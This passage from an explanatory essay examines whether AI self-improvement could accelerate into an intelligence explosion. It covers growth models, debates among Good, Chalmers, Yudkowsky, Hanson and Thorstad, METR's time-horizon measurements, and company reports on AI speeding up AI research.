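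Models with close scores may not have a firm order even on this scale. Epoch's 90 per cent intervals for o3 (145.3 to 148.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (142.6 to 147.3) overlap. A model can also score highly despite being weak at something few of the benchmarks test. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark, based on a complex board game, that tests whether models get better at a task by repeating it. The first results suggested that they struggle to learn from experience.

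### Looking for gaps in the scores

None of these measures has revealed a gap that would mark a new level. Ho and colleagues list 17 well-known models with capabilities between 1.40 and 2.65. The largest step between neighbours is 0.20, about a sixth of the range. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. But other models later scored just above it, so its lead reflected how long rivals took to catch up rather than a barrier they couldn't cross.

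A wide gap might only mean that nobody had built the minds that would fill it. Chimpanzees and humans are far apart today partly because the species between them, such as *Homo erectus*, have died out. The barriers in Lem and Orion's Arm, by contrast, are supposed to limit which minds can exist.

The measure can also create a gap. With Leike and Hutter's heaven and hell, no agent can score between 0.001 and 0.999, although two agents on opposite sides of that gap might differ only in their first action. Real tests can produce a milder version of this. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it will finish the task in about 11 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent per step it will finish in 35 per cent of attempts, and at 99 per cent per step it will finish in 90 per cent. The model improves smoothly, but someone who looks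 only at finished tasks might think it has suddenly acquired a new ability. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the sudden jumps reported in language models come from this kind of scoring.

### Extending the scale upwards

People could still use a scale without gaps to compare the ability of superhuman minds if the general factor also applied to them. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the factor summarises how the minds in a particular group differ, and today's language models learn from similar text by similar methods. A mind with a very different design might combine strengths and weaknesses in ways not seen so far.

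The factor may also weaken as ability rises. In 1989 the psychologists Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found that mental tests correlate much more strongly among people with low IQs than among those with high IQs. Spearman had suspected this in the 1920s. If the same held for machines, a single number would describe them less accurately as they improved, and two superhuman minds could be harder to rank than two ordinary people.

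A general factor also doesn't have to come from a single underlying ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests will correlate if each draws on a large sample of many small, independent abilities, because the samples overlap. On this account, the factor depends partly on which tests people choose. New tests for superhuman minds might overlap less, in which case the old scale would no longer measure a single quantity.

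In its favour, the index has kept working as models have improved greatly since GPT-4, although Epoch has had to keep adding harder benchmarks. Ho and colleagues calculated that the leading model would reach about 4.4 in October 2028 if the trend continued. On the imaginary benchmark above, models at 4.4 and 5.4 would both get practically full marks, so only harder tests could distinguish them. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that even if someone knew a future system would be two "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" better than today's best, it would be unclear which tasks to expect it to do.

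## When self-improvement would accelerate and when it would stall

Ho and colleagues' forecast for 2028 assumes that the recent trend continues. An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would break that trend, because machines would begin to design their own successors. Whether each generation would arrive sooner than the last depends on how much each gain in ability helps produce the next.

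### The argument in steps

Good's two premises were that an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity and that designing machines is one of these activities. If people designed the first such machine, it could therefore design a better one, as long as better machines are possible. Good then assumed that each new machine could do the same. This step is less secure, because each improvement could be smaller than the one before. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 10 per cent more intelligent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, halving each time. Even if the redesigns continued forever, the total improvement would approach only about 21 per cent.

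Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used this pattern to illustrate how an explosion could fail. His own argument has three premises about his levels AI (human), AI+ (above every human) and AI++ (far above every human):

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

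Chalmers assumes in each premise that no disaster, ban or unwillingness stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he makes a much weaker claim about timing than Vinge did.

He supports the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to do it too. His support for the second relies on "extendible" methods, which are ways of making AI that are easy to improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain in software isn't extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. But engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm.

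The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which states that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis needs to hold for only a limited number of steps. If each generation makes its successor 10 per cent more intelligent, the 49th step takes the series past a hundred times its starting intelligence.

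Chalmers offers Alan Turing as evidence. He thinks that Turing's advantage in design ability over an average person was relatively small, yet it enabled Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that one case from the beginning of computing can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement, when the easy discoveries have already been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both points are fair, so Turing's example gives the thesis little support.

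The argument does not require a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers shows that it also works for any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. Other abilities then improve only if they are linked to that one, so a series of machines that are ever better at programming might also become much better at mathematics but no better at diplomacy. However, a machine with no talent for diplomacy might still be able to build one that has it.

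### Yudkowsky's shrinking doublings

In "Staring into the Singularity", the 1996 essay that proposed Perceptual Transcends, Yudkowsky gave a much faster version of the argument. He assumed that computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once machines of human ability do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months and the next three:

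2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. He later disowned the essay. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he returned to the idea with a first doubling of eighteen months, which gives a total of three years, and warned that this was "not supposed to be a realistic vision of the future".

Yudkowsky used the scenario to distinguish self-improvement that continues from a one-time gain. A compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, can optimise its own code and run faster afterwards. But it is no better at optimising than before, so optimising itself again gains nothing. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips, and he guessed that the gain there would also be limited: computers from ten years in the future would speed up the next generation of chips by only a month or so. One reader disagreed, because simulating a new chip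 takes a lot of computing power.

If the engineers were programs running on the chips, the feedback would be much stronger. Once chip speed had doubled six times, they would work 64 times as fast, provided their robots and instruments sped up as well. An obstacle that took them ten years of their own time to overcome would then hold up progress for only about eight weeks of outside time.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much ability a machine gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself. He compared this return to *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago brought the first reactor to a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The output grew this slowly because it depended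 on a small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. If *k* is well below 1, exponentially more work brings only steady gains, and AI never becomes a cheap replacement for skilled people. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. If *k* is far above 1, a single system could improve itself dramatically by rewriting its software or acquiring existing hardware. As in the reactor, delay also matters. A machine can use better software at once, but it may have to wait years for a new chip factory.

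### A model with two numbers

A simple model makes it possible to say what a sufficient return would be. Let *S* be a system's capability and *R* the research effort that goes into improving it. Economists who study innovation often assume that the percentage growth rate of *S* is proportional to

*R*^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*)

The number *λ* is the return to research effort. If it equals 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. The number *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find, since a positive *β* means that the same effort achieves less as *S* rises. While people do the research, *R* depends mostly on how many researchers a company can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, *R* rises with *S*. If the two rise in proportion, the growth rate of *S* is proportional to

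*S*^(*λ* − *β*)

Each doubling of capability then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ* − *β*). With *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.8, that is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes 0.87 of the time of the last. If the first takes one unit of time, all of them together take

1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … = 1/(1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7

With *β* = 1.25, the growth rate falls as capability rises, and each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last, though growth never stops. In Yudkowsky's 1996 example, *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0, because every doubling takes the same amount of work however advanced the chips are.

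| *λ* | *β* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 years |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 25 years |

A slowing process can still be fast if it starts fast. With *β* = 1.25 and a first doubling that takes a month, capability doubles ten times, a gain of about a thousandfold, in about two years.

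In the first two rows, capability becomes infinite at a definite date because the equation is applied far beyond the conditions in which it could be true. With *β* = 0.8 and a first doubling that takes a year, the 44th doubling would take less than a day, and capability would already have grown about nine trillion times. Long before that, *β* would probably rise as the remaining improvements ran out, and Lloyd's limit would still cap the computation possible with each kilogram of matter. Getting more matter doesn't remove the problem because, as Bostrom notes in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the resources of a civilisation expanding through space at the speed of light grow only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential.

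Forecasters have wrongly extrapolated accelerating growth before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in November 2026. The curve described past growth quite well, but growth later slowed, and the population is now a little over eight billion. Self-improvement could also accelerate for a time without showing how far it would go.

### Improvements that get harder

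Hanson raised the problem of *β* in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He imagined an engineer who tries to make itself 1 per cent smarter. If the task stays equally hard, the engineer finishes each round sooner than the last and becomes infinitely intelligent in a finite time. But engineers usually make the easiest improvements first. Students become better at learning as they learn, yet their progress doesn't explode, and average IQ scores rose at a steady rate over the twentieth century. Computers made chip designers more productive, but the designs also became harder, so Moore's law did not speed up.

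These cases show that *β* is greater than zero, but not that it exceeds *λ*. They also involve little of the feedback that Good had in mind. A student who learns calculus can't use it to enlarge her memory, and people with higher IQ scores have not redesigned the human brain. Yudkowsky argues that people have made all their technology with brains of roughly constant design, so past growth may be a poor guide to growth once the designers can change themselves.

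In an exchange with Finney and others, Hanson pointed out that progress accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers became far faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney suggested that computers might matter only once their total power rivalled that of all human brains. Hanson replied that even then, total computing power would double about every two years if it kept growing at its current rate, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

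That reply assumes that computing power would grow at the old rate even when computers did the research. Yudkowsky had challenged Ray Kurzweil on the same assumption. A mind running a million times faster than ours would live through the time from Socrates to Turing in about 21 hours, and he doubted that such minds would still take eighteen months to design the next chip. Hanson distrusts arguments from causes that nobody has measured and prefers to extrapolate from the past. Even so, he inferred in 2008 from earlier transitions, such as those to farming and industry, that the world economy might one day double every week to every month.

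Thorstad supports Hanson's objection with measurements. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. In semiconductors, the output of a given amount of research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going by spending vastly more on research.

The semiconductor figures support the opposite conclusion when put into the model. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Research effort had to rise by a factor of eighteen to keep the growth rate constant, so *β* is only about 0.2 if *λ* is 1. If research effort had risen as fast as the transistor count, progress would have accelerated sharply. A fall in research productivity slows self-improvement only if it is faster than the rise in the machines' own research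 effort.

Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work on chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting in which exponential growth in computing power brought at most linear gains in performance. In a post, Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, reports the same pattern in chess over more than thirty years and uses it to question Good's argument.

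Whether progress accelerates depends largely on the units used to measure it. Under the Elo formula, each 400-point rise in a player's rating multiplies by ten the ratio of game points it wins to game points it loses against a fixed opponent. If a program's rating rises by 400 points a decade, its ratio against its original version goes from one to ten after the first decade and a hundred after the second. The ratio grows exponentially while the rating grows linearly. Chalmers concedes that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. The relevant measure for self-improvement is how much useful research a better system does, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings show.

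### Waiting for experiments and people

Max More, a philosopher and another of the thirteen commenters of 1998, doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to anything greater, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He observed that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not raised it. A very fast human-level mind would still have to do experiments and wait for the results. He also thought that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies before it could change much. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved.

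In his first point, he overlooks an advantage that AI researchers would have over cognitive scientists. Engineers can edit software, run a thousand copies of it and keep the best one, which nobody can do with a colleague's brain. The point about waiting is stronger. Suppose a ten-month research project includes one month of waiting for an experiment to finish. However fast the researchers think and program, the project will take at least a month. Thorstad likewise argues that if a tenth of the work in any process can't go faster, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

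This kind of limit caps the speed of research but still allows a large acceleration, since ten times the present pace would bring a decade of progress in a year. The fixed tenth may also shrink, because better researchers can often replace a slow experiment with a simulation or design one experiment that settles several questions. But some waiting will remain, and even a small amount prevents the doublings in Yudkowsky's series from getting ever shorter.

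More's remarks about companies and money concern the effects of superintelligence on the world, and those effects could come long after its creation. Hanson told Finney that economies have long had far more ideas than they could put into practice. A laboratory could therefore have a mind well beyond human ability while the economy still grew at its ordinary rate.

Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, which is a bolder claim than either of them attacked. He thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders haven't provided it. This objection is reasonable for a thousandfold increase in intelligence, especially since nobody has said what units the increase would be measured in. It is weaker against the claim that automated research could compress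 a few years of progress into one.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers have tried to estimate whether *λ* exceeds *β* in AI software. They usually report the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, which is roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Once AI systems do the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1. The two worked examples above have *r* values of 1.25 and 0.8.

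The chess program Stockfish is a convenient case because its developers record their tests publicly. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated its *r* at about 0.8. Estimates for some other kinds of software are above 1, but the data behind them are poor because nobody knows exactly how much effort went into each improvement.

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has done much of the recent work on this question. In a 2025 Forethought paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that feedback in AI software could plausibly outweigh diminishing returns, even with a fixed supply of chips. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2, and assumed that returns would fall as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress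 into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

These probabilities are partly judgement, because several of the inputs are guesses. The range for *r* includes both acceleration and slowdown, so the evidence doesn't settle which would happen. It does suggest that an explosion, if one occurs, would more likely produce several years' worth of progress than near-vertical growth.

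### The dispute over computing power

The model treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs both researchers to think of experiments and computers to run them. If AI systems multiply the number of researchers a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, most of the new researchers may have to wait for computer time.

Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, companies use about *σ* per cent more computing per researcher. A high *σ* means that one can easily stand in for the other. With *σ* below 1, a fixed supply of chips sets a ceiling on the pace of research, however many researchers there are. In a standard model where the two inputs start out equally important, the ceiling is as follows:

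| *σ* | Greatest possible speed-up from unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate *σ* from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all the computing power available for research, they got a *σ* of about 2.6, which would allow an explosion from software alone. They then assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. These experiments have required much more computing power as the models have grown. On this assumption *σ* was about zero, and extra researchers would be almost useless without extra chips.

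The data cover only four companies over eleven years, and nothing in that period resembles a sudden thousandfold rise in the number of researchers. Still, the contrast between the two results shows that the answer depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Researchers can test thousands of ideas with little compute if methods that work on a small model nearly always work on a large one, but if many methods fail only at full scale, each failure uses up months of time on a company's chips.

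Earlier that year, Davidson had argued at Forethought that a shortage of chips would probably not prevent an explosion, at least in its early stages. He reasoned that if large experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should already have slowed as the largest models outgrew the computing power available for testing, and he saw no sign of this. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. Neither point shows that progress could continue through many doublings on fixed hardware. The number of researchers at AI companies has also risen quickly, which may have hidden a growing shortage of chips.

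### Fast growth without levels

None of these estimates helps determine whether superhuman minds would come in distinct levels. In the model, capability passes through every value between 1 and 1,000, and the same equation applies throughout. An explosion could even be an increase in speed alone. Chalmers points out that growth in speed and intelligence are logically independent, and Yudkowsky's 1996 series involves only speed. It would end with human-level minds that think extremely fast, which Vinge would have called weakly superhuman.

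Levels could also exist without fast growth. In Lem's "Golem XIV", a mind that reaches a zone of silence may be stuck there for good, and a civilisation might need ten thousand years to find a way through each one. In the model, *β* would rise sharply at every barrier. Anyone who expects both such barriers and a rapid climb past several of them therefore has to explain why the barriers wouldn't slow the climb.

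Chalmers considers a similar obstacle, in which small improvements lead to a design that no other small change can improve, just as a climber at the top of a low hill must go down to reach a higher one. He thinks this is less likely when there are a great many ways to change a design, since at least one of them will probably improve it. Designers can also jump to a very different design that looks promising, which natural selection can't do. If he is right, the features that would make an intelligence explosion possible also make fixed levels less likely.

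However, fast growth could easily be mistaken for a new level. If capability doubled ten times in a year, someone who tested the leading system every January would find it about a thousand times more capable than the year before and would miss all the systems in between. Weekly tests would have found them, because each would have existed for a few weeks.

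## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Since 2025, AI companies and outside researchers have tried to measure how much AI contributes to its own development. Their figures for the improvement range from 1 per cent to more than fiftyfold, largely because they measure different things. Some count output, such as lines of code, while others measure progress, meaning how fast new models get better. An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described also requires self-sustaining acceleration, in which the pace of progress keeps rising because each model helps to build the next.

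A company can produce much more output without making much more progress. Suppose that writing code takes up 40 per cent of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it eight times as fast. The other 60 per cent takes as long as before, so development takes 65 per cent of its former time, which makes it only about one and a half times as fast. A speedup also doesn't have to lead to further speedups. If AI tools double the pace of research and later tools add nothing, the company will continue at double its original pace.

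### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR hires professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures:

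*p* = *σ*(*b*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch's index, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the chance is 50 per cent. The model completes 80 per cent of tasks of length *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*). With *h* = 12 hours and *b* = 0.6, that is about 70 minutes, so a model with a twelve-hour horizon may fail one in five tasks of that length.

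According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI system can work alone. AI systems usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The human times used to measure difficulty come from people who are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

In January, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, which uses 228 tasks, up from 170. The first four rows below come from that release, and the last is a later estimate.

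| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | about 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

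From 2019 on, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. Counting only from 2023, METR got a doubling time of 131 days, and counting from 2024, 89 days. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, since METR got 109 days for the period from 2024 with the older set.

Multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models' horizons rose through this easier range between 2023 and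 early 2025, so some of their apparent progress in those years probably comes from measuring difficulty in human time, though that can't explain the growth since then.

In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The estimates also depend heavily on other choices. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. Counting those failures as successes makes the fitted curve steeper, which lowers the model's horizon from 12 hours to 9 even though its results are better. If METR leaves out the tasks that are publicly available online, the horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

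The most serious problem is a shortage of hard tasks. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. In the year since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, horizons had doubled about every five months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, or every two months if it was 66 hours. For Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

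METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives some of the results. Several abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse at work that needs judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. This failure probably matters more for self-improvement than being able to complete programming tasks that are a few hours longer, because deciding what to test is a central part of AI research.

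Time horizons measure progress, not its cause. They would rise in the same way if companies merely bought more chips.

### What the companies count

Measuring what AI contributes to AI research requires data from inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) both report such data. In September, Anthropic also published an index of how much of its research Claude "leads" under human supervision. All these figures are self-reported.

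| Company | Figure | How the company got it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote over 80 per cent of new code in May 2026 | Lines of production code that the company could attribute to Claude | Output |
| Anthropic | The typical engineer added 8 times as much code a day as in 2024 | Lines of code, second quarter of 2026 | Output |
| Anthropic | Researchers produced about 4 times as much as they would without AI | Median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 employees | Output, in the researchers' own opinion |
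| Anthropic | Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February | Ratings by Anthropic's own models | Who does the work |
| OpenAI | Agents worked 3.1 days for every human working day | Total running time in mid-August 2026, in eight-hour days | Effort |
| OpenAI | People stepped in during over half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours | An AI classifier's reading of six months of work | How independently AI works |

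Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that its employees' estimate of fourfold is probably somewhat high too. Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes didn't bring the next model four years closer.

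OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agent work measures effort rather than results, since an agent that runs for eight hours and achieves nothing still adds a full day to the total. The company's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate or limit on how much help the system may have. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

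### Clear goals and open questions

Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing certain checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the gain depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

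METR ran a similar experiment using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six AI models tried to improve on the volunteers' code, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The best two were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1 per cent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5 per cent faster. People in the contest need roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1 per cent. METR estimated that people are better value than even the best of the six models once the budget exceeds about $3,300. The volunteers had already made the easy improvements, so this is a direct example of the falling returns that *β* represents in the growth model. Newer models might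 do better.

AI agents also outperformed human researchers on an AI safety problem with a fixed goal. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of this gap in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

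Agents did less well when experienced researchers judged the results than when a scoring rule did. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on research questions that the original researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both cases. Two cases is a very small sample, but the results fit METR's finding about the tests its staff didn't want.

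Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's judgment directly. It found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the second copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

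### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks measuring progress inside Anthropic by examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing staff. It published its report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that the pace has doubled on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

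This figure measures progress rather than output. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of it. On the simplest reading, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own researchers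 partly disagreed among themselves. METR accepts access to AI companies' models but no payment from them for its work.

The result also depends on three models that Anthropic has not released. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical report that accompanied that model, gave a speed-up of 1.7 without the newest of the three. The blogger Zvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That would fit Epoch's public index, whose highest score has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. METR also acknowledges that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration.

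Anthropic sets its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place before it reaches that threshold. In August Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold, and in September it still reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5. After reading the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above two, so it can't show whether she is right.

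### One-time gain or feedback

Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company would gain much less, because some steps, such as waiting for training runs, take as long as before.

For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to speed up the remaining work as well. Anthropic already met one obstacle to this when Claude began to write code faster than people could review it. Claude now checks proposed changes too. Letting AI choose which experiments get scarce computing power would be a much bigger step.

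CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR thinks AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, and found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year. It was not confident about the bottlenecks, having changed its mind about them several times during the study.

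A single speedup at one company is therefore good evidence that progress has become faster, but weak evidence that the acceleration will sustain itself. If Anthropic's pace stays at about double its old level through 2027, AI will have brought a large one-time gain. If it rises to three or four times the old level while computing power grows no faster than before, feedback will be the more likely explanation.

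Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that a runaway is under way. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart or *AI 2027* predicted. Zvi thinks METR's November report puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Both can be right, because Naam's data measure how much AI can do when it gets a messy task, while METR's report measures how fast models improve when skilled people use AI as an assistant. Naam's evidence matters more for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires machines to need less and less help. Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail.

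Experts closer to the work are more worried. In September 2026, more than twenty researchers published a joint paper, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations may overestimate what AI will be able to do, because a project's length is a poor measure of how much judgment it takes. The same month, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Experts have also underestimated AI's effect on research. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

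### Vinge's range of dates

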